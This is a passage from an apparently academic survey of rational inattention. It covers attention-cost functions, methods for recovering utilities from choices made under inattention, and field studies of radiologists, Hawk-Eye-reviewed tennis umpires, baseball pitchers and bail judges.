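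Over 85 percent of the participants behaved consistently with some attention cost, but only just over half responded to the stakes. Among those who responded, either the Shannon cost or Tsallis entropy, a one-parameter extension of it, best fitted the choices of roughly two thirds. A fixed cost best fitted about a quarter, and normal signals best fitted about a seventh. Only about a third of those who responded behaved consistently with a continuous and convex cost.

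These results support the Shannon family more than Dean and Neligh's do, but the two sets are not directly comparable. Tsallis entropy and generalised entropy belong to the same family, with Tsallis's exponent equal to $2-\rho$. Dewan and Neligh considered only positive exponents, and a $\rho$ of 13.4 corresponds to an exponent of about $-11$, so they did not try entropy costs as steep as the ones Dean and Neligh estimated. Dewan and Neligh's experiment, like the ball experiment, contradicts the prediction about similar states. Under the Shannon cost, someone looking at 38 dots should answer 42 as often as 39, but people's wrong answers were generally not spread evenly.

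Dean and Neligh found a similar mixture of people. In their stakes experiment, the Shannon cost best described 29 percent of participants, and one of the two steeper costs best described 42 percent. The other 29 percent seemed to gather no information. An analyst who fits one smooth cost to such a group may not describe anyone in it, because people who switch from guessing to counting at different stakes produce a smooth curve when their choices are averaged.

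### The case for keeping Shannon

Despite its failures, the Shannon cost has a closed formula for choice probabilities, which reduces to ordinary logit in symmetric problems. It also has only one parameter, which an analyst can estimate from one decision problem. Estimating a cost with two parameters requires choices at two or more levels of stakes from people whose costs are alike, and field data often contain one choice per person. The other posterior-separable costs are still manageable. As de Oliveira and Mensch explain, the analyst subtracts $T$ from the best payoff available at each belief and finds the lowest flat surface that lies on or above the resulting graph. The person uses only beliefs at which the surface touches the graph. But the analyst usually has to find this surface numerically, for every menu and every trial value of the parameters.

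The Shannon cost also produces smaller prediction errors over a narrow range of stakes. An analyst who estimated $\lambda$ from the choices Dean and Neligh's students made at 70 points would predict 79 percent accuracy at 95 points, where their actual accuracy was 75 percent. If he had used their choices at 5 points instead, he would have predicted almost no mistakes at 95.

Other predictions of the Shannon cost have held up. Dean and Neligh cite an experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues in which people could learn about the consequences of a transaction before deciding whether to take part. As the Shannon cost implies, those who found information more costly knew less when they decided and responded more strongly to payment for taking part. Many other cost functions imply the same, so an analyst interested only in such effects does not need to choose among them.

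### Choosing by task

The way people get their information in a given task is the best guide to the form of the cost:

- If no two states are especially easy to confuse and the stakes vary little, use the Shannon cost, with $\lambda$ estimated at stakes close to those of interest. Looking up one of several records in a database is a good example.
- If people judge quantities by eye, or the states have some other natural order of resemblance, use a neighbourhood or log-likelihood-ratio cost.
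- If the stakes vary several-fold, use generalised entropy or a power of mutual information, and combine it with neighbourhoods where resemblance matters too. Changes in the prior can help to decide between the two.
- If people either open a document or leave it closed, use a fixed cost, and estimate it person by person if the data allow.
- If payoffs depend only on an expected amount and resemblance plays no part, a posterior-mean separable cost may save a great deal of computation.

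When a task matches more than one of these descriptions, the analyst can fit each candidate cost function to the data from all but one stake level and see which best predicts accuracy at the level left out. That level should be the highest or the lowest, because several of these functions predict nearly the same accuracy in between.

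## Recovering utilities, and then both, from controlled choices

An experimenter who pays in money, or in chances of winning it, can reasonably claim to know what a right answer is worth to a participant. He cannot claim this when the prizes are mugs or concert tickets, but he still controls the states, the menus and the prior. He can then infer her preferences from her choices, and how precisely he can do so depends mostly on what he is willing to assume about her attention cost.

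### Preferences without a cost function

Suppose a participant can press a left or a right button. One delivers a mug and the other a pen, and a cluttered screen shows which is which. Each button delivers the mug half the time. She presses left 90 percent of the time when the mug is on the left and 70 percent of the time when it is on the right. An observer who saw only the trials with the mug on the right would conclude that she prefers pens, because she gets a pen in 70 percent of them.

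In fact she prefers the mug. Here are 100 of her choices.

| | Got the mug | Got the pen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed left | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Pressed right | 15 | 5 | 20 |

If she preferred the pen, she could do better by pressing right every time she now presses left, which would give her 45 pens instead of 35. NIAS rules out such improvements, so

$$45\,u(\text{mug})+35\,u(\text{pen})\;\ge\;35\,u(\text{mug})+45\,u(\text{pen}),$$

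and the mug must be worth at least as much as the pen. Her presses of the right button imply the same. The example, with buttons and prizes added, comes from Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*. Earlier NIAS served as a test of choices with known payoffs. Here the payoffs are the unknowns, and each inequality is linear in them, so a standard linear programme can find every set of utilities that satisfies them all. In the version they published in 2015, Caplin and Martin present the recovery of utility as one of the condition's applications.

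The inference depends on the mug being worth the same whichever button delivers it. If the observer let utility vary freely with the button and the state, some utility function would fit almost any choices. The observer must also rule out complete indifference, because it satisfies every NIAS inequality.

With these restrictions, some choices fit no strict preference. Suppose the mug is on the left 80 percent of the time and the participant presses each button half the time, whatever the screen shows. Her left presses imply that she likes the mug at least as much as the pen, and her right presses imply the reverse, so only indifference fits. More generally, if she prefers the mug and presses left with probability $p$ when it is on the right, she must press left with probability at least $0.75+0.25p$ when it is on the left. If she prefers the pen, she must press left with probability at most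 $0.25p$ when the mug is on the left. No strict preference fits a probability between these bounds. In Caplin and Martin's experiment, participants made substantial mistakes in every treatment, but their choices always satisfied the inequalities.

NIAS can also leave a great deal open. In another of Caplin and Martin's examples, prizes of $1, $2, $3 and $4 appear in random order on four lines. The participant reads only the top line. She takes it if it offers $3 or $4 and otherwise picks one of the other lines blindly. She then ends up with $3 exactly as often as with $4. If an observer treats the four utilities as unknown, all the NIAS inequalities reduce to

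$$u(\$3)+u(\$4)\;\ge\;u(\$1)+u(\$2).$$

He can't tell from this whether she prefers $4 to $3, or even whether $4 is her least favourite prize, because she never had to choose between them knowing where both were.

The observer learns still less if he has no record of the states and sees only how often people end up with each prize. Caplin and Martin prove that the one remaining restriction is that people must do better on average than by picking blindly. Suppose that people offered three goods take the first 50 percent of the time, the second 30 percent and the third 20 percent. The restriction is then

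$$5u_1>u_2+4u_3.$$

If the third good is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the first could be worth as little as 0.21. The second good might be by far the best of the three but look so much like the third, which is the worst, that people avoid both.

### Bounding utility and cost together

With three or more prizes, an observer can learn about the strength of preferences as well as their order. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Revealed Bayesian Learning*, construct an example with a good, a middling and a bad prize. Suppose a screen is equally likely to be mostly red or mostly blue. A bet on the right colour wins the good prize, and a bet on the wrong one gets the bad prize. The small menu offers only the two bets, and the large menu also offers the middling prize for certain. The table shows 100 choices from each menu.

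| | Bet on red | Bet on blue | Took the middling prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small menu, screen mostly red | 40 | 10 | |
| Small menu, screen mostly blue | 10 | 40 | |
| Large menu, screen mostly red | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Large menu, screen mostly blue | 0 | 20 | 30 |

Let the good prize have utility 1, the bad prize 0, and the middling prize $m$. On the large menu, the person won 20 of her 25 bets on blue. She could have taken the middling prize each time instead, so $m$ is at most 0.8. When she did take it, the screen was mostly blue 30 times out of 50. A bet on blue would have won 60 percent of the time, so $m$ is at least 0.6.

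Comparing the two menus brings in the attention cost. On the small menu, she won the good prize 80 percent of the time. If she had paid attention as she did on the large menu, she would have won it 75 percent of the time. The attention she gave to the small menu can therefore have cost at most 0.05 more than the attention she gave to the large one. On the large menu she got the good prize 45 percent of the time and the middling one 50 percent, a payoff of $0.45+0.5m$. The other attention strategy would have earned her 0.8 there. Writing $K_1$ for the cost of her attention on the small menu and $K_2$ for its cost on the large one, we have

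$$0.35-0.5m\;\le\;K_1-K_2\;\le\;0.05.$$

These costs are measured in units of the difference in utility between the good and bad prizes, so a cost of 0.05 equals the value to her of a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of the good prize.

| Utility of the middling prize | Lowest possible $K_1-K_2$ | Highest possible $K_1-K_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

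So the observer gets a joint set of utilities and costs, and anything he learns about one narrows the possible values of the other. NIAC does not narrow the range of $m$ here, since each value from 0.6 to 0.8 fits at least one difference in cost.

Stronger assumptions about attention narrow the range of possible values for $m$. If the person has a fixed capacity, so that both attention strategies were available to her at no cost, $K_1-K_2$ must be zero and $m$ must be at least 0.7. If she receives the same information whatever the menu, $m$ must be 0.8. This follows because she bets on blue after twice as many signals on the small menu as on the large one, yet on both menus the screen is mostly blue 80 percent of the times she bets on it. On the large menu she should keep betting only after the signals that favour blue most strongly. Since those signals favour blue no more strongly on average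 than the full set she bets on with the small menu, all the signals in that set must be equally strong. On the large menu she then bets after half of them and takes the middling prize after the other half, which is optimal only if she is indifferent between that prize and an 80 percent chance of the good one.

In *Rationalizable learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) show that stronger assumptions also let an analyst infer more about what a person has learned. But the extra precision is only as reliable as the assumptions. People who counted coloured balls paid more attention when more was at stake, so 0.6 to 0.8 is the more credible answer for a task like that.

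With more prizes and menus, the observer can leave the arithmetic to a computer. For problem $i$, let $U_i=\sum_a\sum_s\mu(s)P_i(a|s)u(a,s)$ be the payoff the person actually got. For every pair of problems $i$ and $j$, and every option $a$ she took in $j$, add an unknown $t_{ij}(a)$ for the best use she could make in problem $i$ of what $a$ reveals about the state. The constraints are

$$t_{ij}(a)\ge\sum_s\mu(s)P_j(a|s)\,u(b,s)\quad\text{for every option } b \text{ in problem } i,$$

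$$U_i-K_i\;\ge\;\sum_a t_{ij}(a)-K_j.$$

When $i$ and $j$ are the same problem, the costs cancel and the constraints amount to NIAS. When they differ, the constraints require that she had no reason to swap attention strategies. Some set of costs satisfies this requirement exactly when NIAC holds. The constraints are linear in the utilities and costs, so the observer can minimise and maximise any one utility or cost to find its range.

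If the analyst doesn't know the prior either, each constraint contains products of unknown probabilities and unknown utilities, so the problem is no longer linear. With two states, he can still try one prior after another. Caplin and Dean show that the conditions still rule out some choices even when the prior is unknown, by constructing an example that no combination of prior and strict preference can explain.

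Their example has three options, which we can again describe with mugs and pens. Option $a$ gives a mug in the first state and a pen in the second, option $b$ does the reverse, and option $c$ gives a mug in both. Offered all three, a person takes $a$ in the first state and $b$ in the second, so she always gets a mug. Offered only $a$ and $b$, she always takes $a$. In the first state she chose a mug when she could have had a pen, so she must prefer mugs. But with all three options available, she could have had a mug every time without paying any attention, by taking $c$. Learning the state perfectly must therefore cost her no more than learning nothing. So she should also have learned it when she had only $a$ and $b$, because she could then have taken $b$ in the second state and gotten a mug instead of a pen. The choices from each menu make sense on their own, but the two sets of choices contradict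 each other.

### Utility gaps under the Shannon cost

Inequalities give ranges. To get a single value from a single decision problem, the observer needs a formula for the attention cost. Under the Shannon cost he can take the choice formula for options $a$ and $b$ in the same state, divide one by the other and take logarithms. The result is

$$u(a,s)-u(b,s)=\lambda\left[\ln\frac{P(a|s)}{P(a)}-\ln\frac{P(b|s)}{P(b)}\right].$$

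So a person reveals a preference for $a$ in some state by taking it more often in that state than she does overall. How often she takes $a$ overall doesn't reveal this preference by itself.

Suppose an observer has records for 1,000 tenants who believed that A would be the cheaper tariff with probability 0.65. He doesn't know how much they care about the saving or whether they like A's supplier.

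| | Signed for A | Signed for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A was cheaper | 600 | 50 | 650 |
| B was cheaper | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Tenants chose A over B at odds of 12 to 1 when A was cheaper, 3 to 4 when B was cheaper, and 3 to 1 overall. The formula therefore puts the utility gap between A and B at $\ln 12-\ln 3=\ln 4\approx1.39$ units of $\lambda$ in the first state and at $\ln\tfrac34-\ln 3=-\ln 4\approx-1.39$ in the second. The tenants gain equally from the cheaper tariff whichever it is, and have no feelings about the supplier. (These were the utilities that generated the table.)

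An analyst using ordinary logit would leave out the overall odds and take the logarithm of the odds in each state. The next table compares those results with the correct ones, and with those of an analyst who uses the Shannon formula but wrongly believes that the tenants thought both states equally likely. The last column averages the two gaps, which measures how much the tenants like A's supplier if the saving is the same in both states. All figures are in units of $\lambda$.

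| Method | Gap when A is cheaper | Gap when B is cheaper | Implied liking for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon formula, prior of 0.65 | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Ordinary logit | 2.48 | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| Shannon formula, prior of 0.5 | 1.75 | −1.02 | 0.36 |

An analyst using logit would get the difference between the two states right but mistake the tenants' expectation that A would be cheaper for a preference for A. He would therefore also misjudge the losses from their mistakes. The 150 tenants who signed for A when B was cheaper each lost 1.39, but he would put the loss at 0.29 and so have little reason to recommend a clearer price sheet.

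The analyst with the wrong prior computes $P(a)$ by averaging the two states' choice probabilities with equal weights, which gives 68 percent instead of 75. He could easily make this mistake if he had collected equal numbers of cases from each state, because the equal weights would then match his sample.

We can write the formula more simply in terms of revealed posteriors. By Bayes' rule $P(a|s)/P(a)$ equals $\gamma^a(s)/\mu(s)$, and the prior cancels, which leaves

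$$u(a,s)-u(b,s)=\lambda\ln\frac{\gamma^a(s)}{\gamma^b(s)}.$$

A was cheaper for 600 of the 750 tenants who chose it (80 percent) and for 50 of the 250 who chose B (20 percent). The gap is again $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4$. An observer could therefore estimate the gap by surveying a sample of each tariff's customers to find out how many in each group had the cheaper tariff. The observer would not need to know the tariffs' market shares, provided the tenants' prior matched how often each tariff was actually cheaper.

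The rarest kind of choice limits the precision of the estimate, so the preferences of a person who hardly ever makes mistakes are hard to measure. Here the rarest choice is signing for B when A is cheaper, which only 50 tenants did. The standard error of the first gap is about 0.13 with 1,000 tenants and about 0.40 with 100.

### Other smooth costs

Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a similar inversion works for any cost that is smooth in a suitable sense. For a posterior-separable cost with convex function $T$, it has a simple geometric form. Take the flat surface that touches the graph of $T$ at the revealed posterior of option $a$, extend it to the belief that state $s$ is certain, and call its height there $h_a(s)$. If the person sometimes takes both $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, then

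$$u(a,s)-u(b,s)=h_a(s)-h_b(s).$$

Under the Shannon cost, $h_a(s)$ is $\lambda\ln\gamma^a(s)$, which gives the formula above. If the cost is instead $k$ times the squared change in the probability that A is cheaper, the same tenants have gaps of $0.6k$ and $-0.6k$, which again imply no liking for A. Any function $T$ that is symmetric in the two states gives this result, because the revealed posteriors of 80 and 20 percent are mirror images. If the posteriors had been 90 and 40 percent, the estimated liking would have depended on the cost function.

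Lipnowski and Ravid extend the method to costs that are not posterior-separable by approximating the cost with a posterior-separable one at the observed choices. For mutual information raised to the power $\sigma$, $\lambda$ in the Shannon formula becomes $\kappa\sigma I^{\sigma-1}$, where $I$ is the amount of information the person acquired. Every gap within a decision problem changes by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same, but the factor differs between decision problems whenever $I$ does.

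### Options that a person leaves alone

The equation for the gap holds only for options that the person takes in the state concerned. If she takes $b$ 20 percent of the time in some state, she could have taken it slightly more or slightly less often. She did neither, so the gain from any small change must equal its attention cost, which gives an equation. If she never takes $b$ in that state, she could only have taken it more often. Her choice then shows that the gain from doing so would have been no larger than the attention cost, which gives an upper limit on the utility of $b$ but no lower limit.

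Under the Shannon cost, only options that she never takes in any state pose this problem. Return to the tenant who thinks A is cheaper with probability 0.8 and signs for it without looking. Suppose the observer knows that the saving from the cheaper tariff is worth the same to her in both states, but not how much. Let $x$ be the exponential of that worth divided by $\lambda$. The test for whether an option drops out then requires

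$$\frac{0.8}{x}+0.2x\le1,$$

which holds when $x$ is between 1 and 4. The saving is therefore worth at most $\ln4\approx1.39$ units of $\lambda$ to her, and it could be worth nothing. Without the assumption that it is the same in both states, the observer would have one inequality for two unknown gaps.

Small samples produce the same problem. If none of 50 people took $b$ in some state, the formula returns an infinite gap, although the true probability might easily be 2 or 3 percent. In that case, the observer should report a lower bound on the gap.

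### Pricing a prize with money

All of the gaps so far are in units of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is unknown too, the observer can fix the scale by using money as one of the prizes. Suppose a participant must guess which of two equally likely states has occurred. When a right guess pays $10 she is right 75 percent of the time, and when it wins a pair of concert tickets she is right 90 percent of the time on the same task. Under the Shannon cost,

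$$\lambda=\frac{10}{\ln 3}\approx9.10,\qquad u(\text{tickets})=9.10\times\ln 9=20.$$

The observer has recovered both her attention cost and her valuation of the tickets, which is $20 if her utility is proportional to money. With 50 guesses for each prize, the standard error of that valuation is about $7.

The answer depends entirely on the shape of the cost function between 75 and 90 percent accuracy. The table shows what the tickets would be worth under some alternative cost functions, using the exponent and the $\rho$ that Dean and Neligh estimated from students' guesses about coloured balls.

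| Attention cost | Value of the tickets |
|---|---|
| Squared change in the probability | $16 |
| Shannon | $20 |
| Shannon to the power 4.2 | $550 |
| Generalised entropy, ρ = 13.4 | $860,000 |

The last figure is absurd, but so is the extrapolation, since those students' average accuracy never rose above 75 percent. Using the Shannon cost for people like them causes the opposite error, undervaluing large prizes, because their accuracy responds only weakly to the stakes. A $\lambda$ of about 4.1 fits Caplin and Dean's students at $2. If an observer used it to value an unlabelled prize for which they were right 77 percent of the time, he would estimate about $4.90 for a prize that was actually $30.

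A better method is to look for the amount of money that produces the same accuracy as the tickets. If the participant's accuracy for the tickets is between her 88 percent for $20 and her 91 percent for $30, the tickets are worth between $20 and $30 to her. This inference requires only NIAC, which implies that accuracy cannot fall as the stake rises, so it holds under any attention cost that she subtracts from her payoff. If the $10 prize were the only comparison, we could conclude from NIAC only that the tickets are worth at least $10.

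Matching also doesn't require utility to be proportional to money, since the observer compares the tickets directly with sums that she values about equally. And it removes the effect of any satisfaction she gets from being right. If that satisfaction is worth $w$ dollars, her true stakes are $10+w$ dollars and the value of the tickets plus $w$. The Shannon calculation then gives 20 dollars when the true value is $20+w$ dollars. In a match, $w$ is on both sides and cancels. But the observer needs accurate measurements at several sums of money, and if her accuracy barely responds to the stakes, he will get only a wide range for the tickets' value.

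Once he has the value of the tickets, he can use them as a known stake in the earlier methods for measuring attention costs.

### Checking the utilities across menus

An observer who has recovered the gaps from one menu can predict what the person will choose when some options are removed. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, for a broad class of smooth costs, almost any pattern of choices from the full menu leads to exactly one prediction for every smaller menu. If her choices differ from the prediction, either the cost function is wrong or her utilities have changed.

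Their test turns this into a procedure for any collection of menus. In their example with options $x$, $y$ and $z$, a person chooses from all three, from $x$ and $y$, and from $y$ and $z$. The odds in each state directly give the gaps in units of $\lambda$. The observer can start at $x$, move to $y$ using the gap from the menu $\{x,y\}$, then to $z$ using $\{y,z\}$, and return to $x$ using the full menu. Since this path ends where it began, the gaps along it must add up to zero.

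| State | $x$ minus $y$, from $\{x,y\}$ | $y$ minus $z$, from $\{y,z\}$ | $z$ minus $x$, from the full menu | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

The same rule applies to voltages in an electrical circuit, where Kirchhoff's law requires the differences around any closed loop to sum to zero. Utilities correspond to voltages, and a single utility function explains the choices from all the menus if and only if the utility differences around every loop sum to zero.

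The observer doesn't have to check every loop, because some checks follow from others. In each state, the number of independent checks is the number of pairs of a menu and an option on it, minus the number of options and the number of menus, plus the number of separate groups of menus that share no options with one another. The example has $7-3-3+1=2$ checks per state, or six in all. Lipnowski and Ravid show that with fewer checks, some inconsistent choices would pass.

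The same count shows when utilities are recoverable but not testable. If the person had chosen only from $\{x,y\}$ and $\{y,z\}$, the observer could still compute the gap between $x$ and $z$ by adding the other two gaps, although she never chose between $x$ and $z$. But there would be $4-3-2+1=0$ checks, so he would have to assume the cost function without testing it. An experimenter who plans to recover utilities should therefore include at least one menu that closes a loop.

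Most experimental tests of the Shannon cost require known payoffs, so experimenters either assume that utility is proportional to money or pay in chances of winning. The loop test needs neither, and under the Shannon cost the observer doesn't need to know $\lambda$. The test assumes that the person sometimes chooses each available option in every state. If she never chooses some options on some menus, the loops can all sum to zero even though no utility function fits. If she uses every option but never chooses some of them in particular states, a loop's sum may not be zero even though a utility function fits. With real data, the observer also has to decide whether a sum is further from zero than chance would explain.

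### Choices that require no attention

The experimenter can also remove the need for attention by offering a choice between the tickets and a sum of money, both clearly labelled, and varying the sum until the participant is indifferent. Lipnowski and Ravid note that researchers who measure attention costs sometimes obtain utilities from choices that require no attention. The experimenter can then use those utilities to work out the attention cost in the hard task, as if he had set the payoffs himself.

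Simple choices between lotteries do the same for utilities that money can't easily measure. In the example with three prizes, the middling prize had a utility between 0.6 and 0.8. The experimenter could offer the person a choice between that prize and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of the good prize and a 30 percent chance of the bad one, and tell her the odds. If she takes the middling prize, its utility is at least 0.7, and if she takes the lottery, it is at most 0.7, so either choice halves the range. If she is indifferent, the utility is exactly 0.7, and the experimenter also learns that her attention cost between 0 and 0.05 more on the small menu than on the large one.

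This approach assumes that a prize is worth the same in the easy problem as in the hard one. That assumption could fail if people value a prize more after working for it, or if they misread the odds in a lottery. An experimenter who collects both kinds of choice can check it. If a participant will exchange the tickets for $25 when offered the choice directly, but works as accurately for them as for $40, then either her valuation depends on the setting or something other than the prize motivates her in the task.

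## Professionals whose errors are later observed

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter sets the payoffs or announces the prior. In some professions, however, the true state becomes known after the decision. Cameras record where a tennis ball landed, and a patient whose pneumonia the radiologist missed may get worse and come back. An observer can then assemble state-dependent choice data from ordinary work.

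He still faces two unknowns. A radiologist who misses many cases may be bad at reading X-rays, or she may read them well and be anxious to avoid false alarms. Suppose she considers a miss as bad as $w$ false alarms. She should then diagnose pneumonia whenever her probability $p$ that the patient has it satisfies

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+w}.$$

If $w$ is 9, she diagnoses the disease once its probability reaches 10 percent. If $w$ is 1, she waits until 50 percent and misses more patients, though her eyesight is the same. Counting both misses and false alarms helps but doesn't determine $w$, which is the rate at which she would trade one for the other. The data contain only the pair of error rates she chose, not the other pairs she could have had. NIAS confines $w$ to a range, which is wide when she is well informed.

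### The same patients for every radiologist

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) compares radiologists who are assigned patients almost at random, so each sees a similar mix of cases. It shows that this comparison partially identifies both their skill and their preferences.

Suppose two radiologists each read X-rays from 1,000 comparable patients. The first diagnoses 70 patients and misses 10 cases. The second diagnoses 90 and misses 20. We may not know how many diagnoses were right, since diagnosed patients get treatment whether or not they need it. But if $N$ patients in each group had pneumonia, the first radiologist found $N-10$ of them and the second found $N-20$. Their false alarms number

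$$70-(N-10)=80-N \quad\text{and}\quad 90-(N-20)=110-N.$$

The second radiologist therefore raised 30 more false alarms and missed 10 more cases, whatever $N$ is. A difference in weights alone can't explain this, because a radiologist who was equally skilled but worried more about misses would have missed fewer cases.

Real radiologists who diagnose more patients also miss more cases. In the working-paper version, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimate that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and that this leads the less skilled to diagnose on weaker signs. If $w$ is 9, a skilled radiologist can bring her estimated probability of disease well below the 10 percent cut-off for most healthy patients. A less skilled one is left with an estimate of, say, 12 percent for many of them, so she diagnoses them all, yet she still misses sick patients who look healthy to her.

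In data on 4.67 million chest X-rays, skill accounts for 39 percent of the variation in diagnoses and, as the trade publication Health Imaging reported, 78 percent of the variation in misses. These estimates require a fuller model than the ranking does. They matter for policy because a rule that made everyone diagnose the same share of patients would force less skilled radiologists to miss even more cases. Chan and colleagues find that improving skill works better than uniform guidelines. They also warn researchers who use assignment to different doctors as a natural experiment, because anyone who assumed that these radiologists differed only in strictness would conclude that diagnosing more patients causes more missed cases.

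The separation depends on random assignment of cases to radiologists. If a hospital sent its hardest cases to its best radiologists, those radiologists would look less skilled than they are. The separation would also fail if some radiologists' misses were discovered more often than others', perhaps because their patients were more likely to return to the same hospital.

Accuracy depends on the stakes as well as on attention costs, so what Chan and colleagues call skill may include how much a radiologist cares about errors. A hospital would need to separate this concern from attention costs before paying for training.

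### When the consequences of an error change

Tennis offers unusually complete data because the Hawk-Eye camera system records where a ball lands whatever the umpire calls, with a reported average error of 3.6 mm. From 2006, players at major tournaments could challenge a call, and a large screen then showed the whole stadium whether the umpire had been wrong. Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' initial calls in 109 matches without review and 589 with it.

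Review changed the consequences of the two errors differently. When review overturns a wrong "in" call, the challenger usually just wins the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start an argument.

Umpires' errors changed accordingly. The share of balls within 20 mm of the line that they called in rose from 42.8 to 49.0 percent. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on balls just outside the line and fell on balls just inside it.

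Early drafts of the paper, titled *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, used a Shannon model to turn such changes into weights. The table reconstructs 1,000 calls within 100 mm of the line under each regime, using the rates and estimates in those drafts. The last two rows use the previous section's formula for utility gaps, with a single $\lambda$.

| | Before review | Under review |
|---|---|---|
| In balls called in | 464 | 469 |
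| In balls called out | 83 | 63 |
| Out balls called in | 56 | 62 |
| Out balls called out | 397 | 406 |
| Weight of a wrong out call, in units of λ | 1.64 | 1.88 |
| Weight of a wrong in call, in units of λ | 2.04 | 2.00 |

The 1.64, for example, is $\ln(464/83)-\ln(520/480)$. If $\lambda$ stayed the same, the weight umpires put on wrong out calls rose by about 15 percent, and the weight they put on wrong in calls hardly changed. Even if review also changed $\lambda$, the ratio of the first weight to the second rose from 0.80 to 0.94.

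Separating utilities from attention costs here depends mostly on the Shannon formula. With NIAS alone, a wrong out call before review could have been from 0.12 to 4.8 times as bad as a wrong in call. One draft also used NIAC to compare the two regimes, for balls within 20 mm of the line. If umpires minded an overturned in call exactly as much as they had minded an uncorrected one, they minded an overturned out call between one and three times as much.

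In one draft, Almog and colleagues reported that umpires came to care 37 percent more about wrong out calls that a review overturned. Players challenged only about 45 percent of wrong out calls, so the average increase across all wrong out calls is 17 percent, close to the 15 percent above.

The estimates for the closest balls are less reliable. A draft that fitted the model to balls within 20 mm of the line implied that an overturned out call was twice as bad for umpires as an uncorrected one had been. The draft appears to have used the share of in balls called in (60 percent) and of out balls called out (75 percent) where the formula requires revealed posteriors. If those figures were posteriors, only 40 percent of the balls would have been in, but about 52 percent were. With the correct posteriors, both weights fall, by about 10 percent for wrong out calls and 21 percent for wrong in calls,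 because umpires became slightly less accurate on these balls. The ratio of the weights again rises from about 0.8 to 0.94, so the relative shift is the more reliable finding.

In the current version, Almog and colleagues leave the Shannon model out of the main text and say only that the changes are associated with review. Almost all the tournaments without review came before those with it, so anything else that changed over those years could be responsible. A leading official told them that umpires' training, assessment and positioning had not changed substantially. They also can't follow individual umpires, so the weights describe a changing group of crews.

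### When the payoffs are on record

In baseball, the analyst can measure payoffs directly. A pitcher chooses between a fastball and some other pitch, and the state is the game situation, including the score, the runners on base and the count of balls and strikes. Each pitch changes the team's chance of winning by an amount the analyst can estimate from past games.

If players took in the whole situation at no cost, fastballs and other pitches should do equally well in every situation. Where fastballs did better, pitchers would throw more of them and batters would prepare for them, until the advantage disappeared. In *Rational Inattention in the Infield*, Bhattacharya and Howard (2022) examined millions of Major League pitches and found that payoffs differ between pitch types.

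They explain the differences with the Shannon cost. Let $v_s(f)$ and $v_s(n)$ be the pitcher's payoffs from a fastball and from another pitch in state $s$, given how batters prepare. The choice formula then implies

$$\ln\frac{P(f|s)}{P(n|s)}=\ln\frac{P(f)}{P(n)}+\frac{v_s(f)-v_s(n)}{\lambda}.$$

The analyst can estimate $1/\lambda$ from how strongly pitch choice responds to the payoff difference. He must assume that pitchers want the payoff he has measured, so Bhattacharya and Howard repeated their tests of the payoff differences using a measure of the pitcher's own performance.

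Pitchers did throw more fastballs when fastballs were more valuable. They responded more strongly when their attention costs were probably lower, which Bhattacharya and Howard judged from the team's emphasis on data analysis, the pitcher's age, the temperature and the timing of the game. Play also came closer to the full-information prediction in situations that mattered more for the result, although the evidence for this is indirect. Bhattacharya and Howard show in an appendix that the same predictions follow from a limit on information instead of a cost.

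Random errors in choosing pitches could produce all of these patterns, so Bhattacharya and Howard add a test that such errors could fail. If fastballs were much better on average across all situations, a rationally inattentive pitcher would throw only fastballs and not bother to assess each situation. Rational inattention therefore implies that pitchers who mix fastballs with other pitches get nearly equal average payoffs from the two, and Bhattacharya and Howard find this in the data.

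Valuing a win at about $10 million, Bhattacharya and Howard estimate that the attention pitchers use costs $233 per pitch. Learning the state completely would cost $9,755, equivalent to about a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of winning. The larger figure is hard to interpret, though, because a pitcher with two options never needs to know everything about the state.

Private information would distort these estimates. If a pitcher avoids his curveball because he knows it isn't working that evening, but the records show that curveballs usually do well in such situations, he will look inattentive and the estimate of $\lambda$ will be too high. The attention proxies have similar problems. Age, for example, may affect how hard a pitcher throws as well as how quickly he thinks.

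$\lambda$ may also change when the stakes change. In *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*, Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2025) found that umpires judging pitches put more effort into calls with higher stakes, but that effort on earlier calls led to more errors later. In their 2021 working paper, Archsmith and colleagues report that this effect disappeared after the break at the end of an inning, and that umpires paid less attention when they expected more important calls to come.

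When an umpire who behaves this way attends to a pitch, he gives up effort and some accuracy on later pitches. The analyst sees only the two combined. If important calls tend to come when the umpire is already tired, his accuracy will rise only a little with the stakes, and the analyst may conclude that he cares little about them. To avoid this mistake, the analyst could compare calls that have different stakes but come equally soon after a break, with similar stakes expected later in the inning.

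### When the truth appears only after some decisions

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial try to predict who will fail to appear in court or commit a crime, but the outcome can be observed only for defendants who are free. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls this problem by its common name, "selective labels". In the data that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) describes, judges set bail for 31 percent of defendants, and 45 percent of those later got out. About 17 percent of all defendants therefore stayed in jail, and no one can know what they would have done if released.

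With these outcomes missing, NIAS gives only one of the two limits it could otherwise place on a professional's preferences. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of those released, or 15 percent, fail to appear. If she releases anyone whose risk is below some cut-off, the cut-off must be at least 15 percent. The share of the 300 detained defendants who would have failed to appear would give an upper limit. Without that share, her cut-off could be anything from 15 to 100 percent.

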